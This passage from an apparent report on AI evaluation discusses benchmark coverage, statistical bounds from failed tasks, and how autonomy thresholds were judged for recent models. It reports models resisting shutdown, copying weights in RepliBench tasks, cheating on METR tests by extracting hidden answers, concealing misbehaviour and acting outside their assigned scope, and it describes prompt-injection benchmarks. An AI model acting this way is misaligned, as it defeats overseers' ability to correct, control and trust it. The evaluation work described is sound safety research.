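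Across all 43 benchmarks, most tasks fall under computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of US workers. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management tasks are digital, yet only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involve management. For legal work, the figures are 70% and 0.3%. Activities that involve other people are also scarce. Wang and colleagues think these gaps exist because benchmark designers find it convenient to use tasks with clear instructions and easily checked answers. SWE-bench's filters also favored such tasks.

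The mapping seems accurate enough for comparisons this large. People who checked a sample agreed with the mapping about 90% of the time, although the main text and the appendix give slightly different figures and describe the sample differently. Some tasks have no single right category, such as building a music recommendation system, which could count as media work or computing. A gap of one or two categories between benchmarks therefore means little.

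A more serious limitation is that one task is enough to cover a category. A benchmark with a single question about staff rotas would count as covering management. The 85.4% figure for activities therefore shows that most activities appear in at least one task, not that they are tested well. Like Messick, Wang and colleagues distinguish between relevant and representative tasks. They find that 27% of tasks involve only one activity, while real work usually combines several.

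The job market is also the wrong standard for judging coverage in some decisions. It suits questions about which jobs agents might change, but no occupation in O\*NET covers dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself to a rented server. A model could also be very bad at legal work and still be dangerous. Someone assessing autonomy risk therefore needs a list of categories based on the possible harms.

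### Safety benchmarks and agent risks

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, start from such a list. They catalogue 40 benchmarks that test whether agents behave safely, and compare them with ten kinds of risk. For each pair, they record whether the risk is the benchmark's main target, a secondary one or absent. A benchmark can have more than one main target:

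| Risk | Benchmarks that mainly target it |
|---|---|
| Harm from several agents interacting | 9 |
| Corrupted or lost memory | 7 |
| Autonomy and loss of control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Malicious instructions hidden in data | 5 |
| Misuse of tools | 5 |
| Carrying out harmful requests | 4 |
| Pursuing a goal in unacceptable ways | 4 |
| Harm to the surroundings | 3 |
| Unreliable behaviour | 0 |

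The six benchmarks on autonomy and control cover abilities that SWE-bench does not test. One of them, RepliBench, has 86 tasks on copying a model's weights, setting up computers to run them and remaining on those computers afterwards. Others test whether agents resist shutdown or secretly sabotage the work they are given.

Li and colleagues warn that counts like these can make coverage look deeper than it is. All six autonomy benchmarks run in sandboxes, isolated environments where the agent can't affect anything outside. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 use sandboxes and only one uses live systems. In 26, the agent has a fixed, limited set of tools, so it may look safe because it had no means of doing harm.

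The empty row shows that no benchmark mainly tests whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rewords a request, or whether an early mistake leads to worse ones many steps later. Seven benchmarks cover such problems incidentally. This row might be one of the most important for the booking service, which would receive the same few requests in hundreds of different wordings.

The coding is less reliable than the precise counts suggest. One author assigned the categories, and three language models then reviewed them, suggesting no change to 99.1% of the entries. Li and colleagues say this figure probably overstates reliability, because the models were shown the existing answers. A second person working independently would have been a better check.

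Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks to see whether the benchmarks ranked them similarly. They measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), and got 0.10, no better than chance. If that is right, you can infer very little about a model's safety on one benchmark from its safety on another.

But the result depends heavily on AgentDojo, a test of whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in their data. Three of the strongest models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, obeyed them in every case. Li and colleagues consider this a real weakness in the models because results were similar across AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. But the results would be just as similar if the scale had been reversed by mistake, and reversing the AgentDojo column in the published table would raise *W* to roughly 0.5. Someone should repeat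 the comparison before anyone relies on it.

### What a run of failures rules out

An empty cell provides no evidence either way, and a nearly empty one provides very little. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's formula for the chance of *n* failures in a row, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, can show how little. Setting it to 5% and solving for the success rate *p* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures, known as the 95% upper bound:

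upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Here is what the formula gives for some task counts from SWE-bench Verified and METR's suite:

| Tasks, all failed | Upper bound | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | SWE-bench Verified tasks of more than four hours |
| 5 | 45% | METR tasks of more than 16 hours, early 2026 |
| 45 | 6% | SWE-bench Verified tasks of more than one hour |
| 500 | 0.6% | All of SWE-bench Verified |

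A model that failed all three of the longest SWE-bench tasks could still succeed at most tasks of that kind. A model that failed all 45 tasks over an hour long might still succeed at one in 16, which is enough for someone who can try repeatedly. If it had succeeded at one of the 45, the upper bound on its success rate would rise from 6% to about 10%.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but tasks from one project often share obstacles. Suppose the 45 tasks come from five projects with nine tasks each, and results within a project have a correlation of 0.25. By a standard approximation, they provide about as much information as 45/(1 + 8 × 0.25) = 15 independent tasks, and the bound rises to about 18%. Repeating a task adds even less information. METR found that GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, so ten failures on one of those tasks would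 show little about the others.

The bound also applies only to tasks like those in the sample. Li and colleagues tried 50 attacks from InjecAgent, which hides malicious instructions in the data an agent receives from its tools, and none worked on the model Qwen 3.5 Plus. They give an upper limit of 7% for the attack success rate, slightly higher than the formula's 6% because they used a different method. Yet on AgentDojo, which tests the same general weakness, the model followed the hidden instructions half the time. The 7% limit may be correct for InjecAgent's attacks, but it does not apply to AgentDojo's. It may not even hold for all of InjecAgent, because Li and colleagues used the first 25 attacks of each of two types instead of a random sample.

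If evaluators calculate a separate 95% bound for each of 20 independent cells in a table, there is up to a 64% chance that at least one bound is too low. To be 95% confident in all 20 bounds together, they can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/20, which doubles the bound for 45 failures to about 12%.

The conflict between depth and breadth that Messick describes is especially severe here. Long, realistic tasks take so much time that a test can include only a few. Bringing the upper bound below 10% requires 29 failures. If each task cost as much as the $20,000 compiler project, 29 tasks would cost $580,000 for one cell and one model.

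For projects of that size, evaluators can learn more by testing a step that every version of the project requires. For example, an agent that can't set up a server can't run a booking service on one. If it failed all of 29 cheap and varied server tasks, evaluators could put its success rate on the whole project at no more than about 10%, as long as the tasks are typical and nobody else sets up the server for it.

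### A coverage table for autonomous software engineering

The table below applies the procedure to the evaluations of agents' software work. "Direct" means agents did this kind of work largely on their own and someone checked the result. "Indirect" means people shared the work, or the tests contained only part of it. "Missing" means the method has produced no useful evidence. The marks are judgements, and some are debatable.

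| | SWE-bench Verified | Other coding benchmarks | Longer task suites | Single long projects | Uplift trials | Workplace records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work: fixing bugs | Direct | Direct | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |
| Work: designing new software | Missing | Indirect | Indirect | Direct | Indirect | Indirect |
| Work: deploying software | Missing | Missing | Indirect | Direct | Missing | Indirect |
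| Work: running a service for weeks | Missing | Missing | Missing | Indirect | Missing | Missing |
| Work: obtaining money and servers | Missing | Missing | Missing | Indirect | Missing | Missing |
| Work: open-ended research | Missing | Missing | Indirect | Direct | Missing | Indirect |
| Length: under four hours | Direct | Direct | Direct | Missing | Indirect | Direct |
| Length: four hours to a day | Direct | Indirect | Direct | Indirect | Indirect | Direct |
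| Length: several days or more | Missing | Indirect | Direct | Direct | Missing | Missing |
| Goal: clear and written down | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | Indirect | Indirect |
| Goal: vague or changing | Missing | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |
| Environment: live services and other people | Missing | Missing | Missing | Direct | Indirect | Indirect |
| Environment: people trying to exploit the agent | Missing | Missing | Missing | Direct | Missing | Missing |
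| Conduct: cheating or faking results | Indirect | Direct | Direct | Direct | Missing | Missing |
| Conduct: accepting correction or shutdown | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

SWE-bench Verified provides direct evidence for four of the 15 rows. Other benchmarks and longer suites add a good deal of evidence about length but much less about the kind of work or the environment. Single long projects fill the most gaps, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' argument for running them alongside benchmarks.

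The rows on running a service and obtaining money are nearly empty, although they are the closest to OpenAI's old example of an agent that rents a server and completes freelance jobs. The little evidence in them comes mainly from a small shop that Claude ran with help from people. An evaluator with money for one more test would probably learn more from having an agent maintain a real web service for a month than from testing it on another thousand bug fixes.

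The last row is entirely missing because these methods measure whether agents can do the work, not whether they let people stop them. Safety benchmarks can help fill this gap. Li and colleagues describe one with 13 models and over 100,000 trials, in which Grok 4 resisted shutdown 97% of the time. The trials took place in a sandbox, so the result would be indirect evidence of how an agent in charge of a real service would behave.

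In a working version of the table, each cell should also list the number of independent tasks, the number of successes and the resulting bounds, because a mark alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. SWE-bench Verified is marked "Direct" for tasks that take four hours to a day, but it has only three of them. The "Direct" mark for people trying to exploit the agent is based on one shop and a group of journalists.

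A table with no empty rows could still leave gaps in coverage, because each row describes only one condition. The six kinds of work, three lengths, two kinds of goal and a choice between isolated and live environments make 6 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations. The Bun port was long but had a clear goal and an expert supervisor. The iPhone app involved a live service but was small. Neither shows what happens when an agent spends weeks developing software for real customers who keep changing their minds. Evaluators can't test all 72 combinations, so they should start with the ones the decision depends on.

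### Could one general ability fill the gaps?

There is a strong argument that most of this work is unnecessary. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so even a narrow test might measure a general ability that also determines performance in the empty cells. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests are also positively correlated.

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked models in exactly the same order. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

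Epoch uses this pattern to build its Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is from the scores of models that have taken several of them, and gives models more credit for doing well on the harder ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that, in an earlier version with 39 benchmarks, this single number could be used to reproduce most models' individual benchmark scores well.

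The index also agrees with human preferences collected outside benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.934 across 53 models between the index and ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tests the idea more strictly, using 96 model configurations with scores on the same 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and GDPval, imitate paid or practical work. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the average of the other 11. This average accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. More complicated predictors added only a little, and with some statistical methods they added nothing.

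If one model scores much better than another on existing benchmarks, it is sensible to guess that it is also more likely to manage a job neither has been tested on. When scores rise on dozens of benchmarks, it would be reckless to assume that untested abilities have stayed the same.

But part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Similarly, height predicts vocabulary fairly well across a school, because older children are taller and know more words, but poorly within a single class. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks covering a wide range of dates show higher correlations for this reason. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the data are also compatible with no reduction.

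The agreement with other measures is less impressive for the same reason. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds its own capability scale, which correlates at 0.93 with Epoch's index and at 0.88 with release date. It concludes that almost any competent measure would pass such checks, and that the data don't show whether capability has one dimension or several.

Correlation between two tests also doesn't measure how high the scores are on either. Suppose three models fix 60%, 75% and 90% of bugs, and can keep a service running for a month 2%, 5% and 8% of the time. The scores correlate perfectly, but nobody could work out the 8% from the 90% without testing some models on the service. Real differences between types of task can be just as large. METR's time horizons vary widely between fields, and Kapoor and colleagues report that horizons for operating a computer through its screen are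 10 to 100 times shorter than for text-based work.

Zhu's 77% doesn't solve this problem, because the method learned to predict scores on the hidden benchmark from other models' scores on it, and an empty cell has no scores to learn from. Zhu also left the other three work benchmarks among the predictors, and says that hiding all four at once would have been a sharper test. Even with these advantages, the typical error was almost half a standard deviation, which is more than 9 points on a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

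Scores on Epoch's index have no absolute meaning either, because Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and there is no maximum. A score of 160 doesn't show whether a model can rent a server. Epoch also notes that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field, so a low score can't rule out dangerous capabilities in a particular field.

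Training can also break the correlation. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without improving it generally. Because the correlations come from existing models, predictions based on SWE-bench scores may overestimate the next model's ability to run a service if a company trains it heavily on bug-fixing. If the company trained it to run services instead, its SWE-bench score would underestimate that ability and give too little warning.

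The general pattern is most useful once a cell contains some results. An evaluator could test four or five existing models on keeping a service running, compare their results with their index scores, and use the relationship to predict the next model's results. Testing the new model on a few of the same tasks would show whether the relationship still holds. If the model does much better or worse than predicted, the evaluator should trust the new results over the index and test that cell more thoroughly.

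## How autonomy thresholds are decided when benchmarks run out

When a new model passes most of a developer's tests, the developer still has to decide whether it has crossed an autonomy threshold. In three decisions from 2026, developers and their outside evaluators relied mainly on staff opinion and comparisons with other models.

### The current thresholds

Model autonomy is no longer one of OpenAI's main risk categories. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a version that concentrates on more specific risks, and the closest category is now AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect in July, also concentrates on AI research. In paraphrase, the thresholds are:

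| Threshold | What would meet it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI research is fully automated, as shown by a superhuman research-scientist agent, or by several months in which a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
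| Anthropic, automated AI R&D | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of AI |

OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For models that reach the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development.

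OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds for AI self-improvement cover less of autonomy than its old category did. An agent that rented servers and completed freelance jobs would have met half of the old Medium level, but neither ability counts towards the new thresholds. OpenAI moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of areas that it researches without setting High or Critical thresholds.

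Anthropic's second condition is a doubling of the speed of progress, which is more demanding than a doubling of researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and better algorithms make it three times as effective, for a ninefold gain. At double speed, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough to achieve that, because experiments also need computing power. Anthropic (2026) reworded the policy in April because readers could have taken an earlier version to mean productivity.

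The new pace must be double both the pace Anthropic would have expected and the fastest it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without much help from AI. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Neither company's threshold depends on a benchmark score. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so its policy calls for a strong argument instead. That is reasonable when tests go out of date so quickly, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever makes the argument.

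*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI should define "superhuman research-scientist" and let independent bodies decide when a model qualifies. It points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but that the model's system card (the safety report published with it) lists no outside tests for self-improvement.

When a threshold is vague, people can disagree about whether a model has reached it even after an incident. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports a dispute about whether OpenAI's models had already reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if they hadn't, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works.

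The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. But it promises to delay a model that crosses the AI R&D threshold if it can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

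### Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it was still using an older threshold called AI R&D-4. A model would reach this threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic.

SWE-bench Verified played little part in deciding whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold. The *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* lists a hard subset of it as a test for an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic had built two sets of AI research tasks, but Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer help rule the threshold out. On one of them, the model more than doubled its result when it used an experimental scaffold instead of Anthropic's standard one.

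Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff and on their impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks. It reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job, even with the scaffolding likely to be available soon. An internal team reviewed the case, and Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the final decision.

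Anthropic later used the same survey in a report on the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with it. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have had to choose "Unlikely", and the result would have looked unanimous.

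Five people initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It warned that following up only with people whose answers imply a higher risk can bias a survey towards reassuring results. Anthropic also told respondents on the form that it would use their answers to rule the threshold in or out, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

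Even in a better survey, 16 opinions about one model wouldn't be equivalent to 16 independent tests of it, because colleagues share information and may share the same blind spots. METR's productivity trial is another reason for caution about such opinions, since experienced developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Its reasons included its own evaluations and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated an important field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Experience from public use is good evidence, but a developer doesn't have it when deciding whether to release a model.

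The verdict could have gone the other way if more staff had thought the model was ready and stood by that answer. But a mistake would have had limited consequences. AI R&D-4 required a security standard that Anthropic already met and a written case explaining how it had addressed the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic had promised to write such a report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 in February. Meeting the requirements regardless of the verdict is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, provided the developer can already supply the required safeguards.

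### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an outside evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated so often that METR couldn't determine its time horizon. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR said that none of its estimates was a robust measure of what the model could do.

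METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Together these suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. Much higher scores on those benchmarks, or a sharp break in the trend, would have undermined the conclusion.

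METR still used benchmarks, but to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with other models rather than to establish an upper limit on what it could do alone. This works if people know from experience that the other models can't automate research. The method is also quick, takes few resources, and is probably right most of the time.

Comparing each new model only with the previous one can miss large gains that build up gradually. If each new model could do tasks only 20% longer than the last, none would seem far ahead, but after ten models the tasks would be about six times as long. Anthropic warns that gradual improvement on one of its biology tests can likewise hide the crossing of an important threshold. Evaluators can guard against this by comparing each new model with a fixed older one, and by regularly giving the best current model a long project of the kind the threshold describes.

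METR had more access than most outsiders. OpenAI let it use a version of the model called "railfree", read the model's unedited chain of thought, and learn about internal incidents. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions or tone, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on private information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

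METR focused on what the model could do, because it considered limited ability the main barrier to a catastrophic loss of control. It also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI separately found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user had asked for in coding tasks, though this was still rare. In incidents in 2026, including the one that prompted OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), agents acted outside their assigned scope, a behaviour that task scores do not record.

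METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the bad behaviour, since that suggests OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if a future model seemed to behave much better, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators can't determine whether it has from tests just before release, and would need to see the developer's internal systems.

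### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic used the new threshold when it assessed Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. It judged that Opus 5 was about as capable at AI research as an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, and was not close to being able to replace Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. It concluded that Opus 5 hadn't crossed the threshold, which means it didn't think AI had doubled the pace of progress in the way its policy describes.

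This bar is higher in one way than the one for Opus 4.6. The old threshold was about replacing an entry-level researcher, while the first condition of the new one is about replacing the whole research staff, so a model could pass the old threshold and still fall short of the new condition. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes the same objection to Anthropic's rewritten threshold for biological and chemical weapons, a change Anthropic described as a clarification.

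The second condition partly makes up for this. METR had complained that Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 considered only full automation. Research could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction, and a test of whether progress has doubled could detect that.

A measure of AI capability would be slow to show that the pace of progress had doubled. Suppose the measure normally rises by 16 points a year. At double speed it would rise by 32, so after three months it would be only 4 points higher than at the normal pace, and one unusually good model could explain that. Anthropic's policy lets the company act on a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. Otherwise, it might have to wait through several releases to be sure.

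The evidence seems to come much closer to meeting the second condition than the first. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which is roughly what the policy describes. But the estimate was very uncertain, and Anthropic compares current progress with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI, which may be a higher baseline than METR's.

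Anthropic's own records don't resolve this either, because its R&D Automation Index measures how people and AI divide the work, not how fast the models are improving. When an estimate could fall on either side of a threshold, it seems sensible to prepare the safeguards for the higher side, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6.

### Whether any current benchmark will still be useful in 2027

One evaluation researcher predicted in early 2026 that, if AI kept improving at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities. The researcher argues that harder tests cost more and take longer to build, so models may saturate them before they are finished. In 2024, many academics were shocked that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had cost about $100,000. The researcher estimates that timing people on a new set of much longer tasks could easily cost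 over $1 million.

The prediction seems likely to be right about autonomy. The best models went from failing most of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks to solving most of them in eight months. Some benchmarks from 2026 will probably remain difficult for longer, especially those that ask agents to build large systems. But a low score on these may not rule out much risk, because a model could be dangerous without being able to rebuild a database program. An old benchmark has the best chance of ruling out a harm if it tests a simple step that every route to that harm requires, but the leading models can already do many of those steps.

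A saturated test may also stop giving useful warnings. Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training could run online influence campaigns, and the model scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. That may be fair, since an easy test is better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. But if developers treat low scores as reassuring and dismiss high ones, the test can never warn them of danger. Developers should decide before running such a test what they will do if a model passes it.

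The researcher who made the prediction considered three alternatives to benchmarks and saw problems with each:

- **Surveys and forecasts.** Outside forecasters may know too little about the newest models, while the public may distrust a developer's survey of its own staff.
- **Uplift studies.** These are difficult to organise and can take months, by which time the developer may have released a better model.
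- **Outside assessors.** The arrangements are still new, and they work only if the public trusts the assessors.

METR recommends that Anthropic survey more people, word its questions neutrally, and let respondents choose a probability below 1%. These changes would take little effort, but they wouldn't make staff better at predicting what a model could do with tools that nobody has built yet. Developers could also get results sooner by studying work they need to do anyway, though this would provide weaker evidence about cause and effect, as other company records do.

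Anthropic has written rules that would make outside review more independent. METR reviewed the case for Opus 4.6 under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic didn't use that power or remove anything. Under Anthropic's current policy, reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and must be free to publish criticisms that don't reveal confidential information. They would see a nearly complete version of the risk report and have 30 days to comment.

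However, Anthropic is required to commission this review only if it has both decided that a model has crossed the AI R&D threshold and removed important information from the public report. Outsiders would be most useful for checking whether a model has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic decides that before any review is required. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for a review at any time, and it should probably do so whenever the decision is close.

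Better measurement can't solve the problem indefinitely. If models become able to automate research or cause serious harm, an accurate test will show that they can. Developers will then need evidence that their safeguards work, because they can no longer argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

### What the EU's code asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, it treats loss of control as one of four specified serious risks, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out risk tiers under the same four headings.

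Developers who sign this part of the code agree to use state-of-the-art evaluations, which can include benchmarks, attempts to break safeguards, and uplift studies. They also have to do open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour and the limits of what a model can do. Reporting only a SWE-bench score would not meet this requirement.

The code also calls for scientific rigour, including evidence that results hold outside the test. Developers have to try to bring out a model's full abilities and allow for the possibility that it is deliberately underperforming. They must use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or they have searched and found no one suitable. The second exception could matter for autonomy, since few organisations have the experience to test it.
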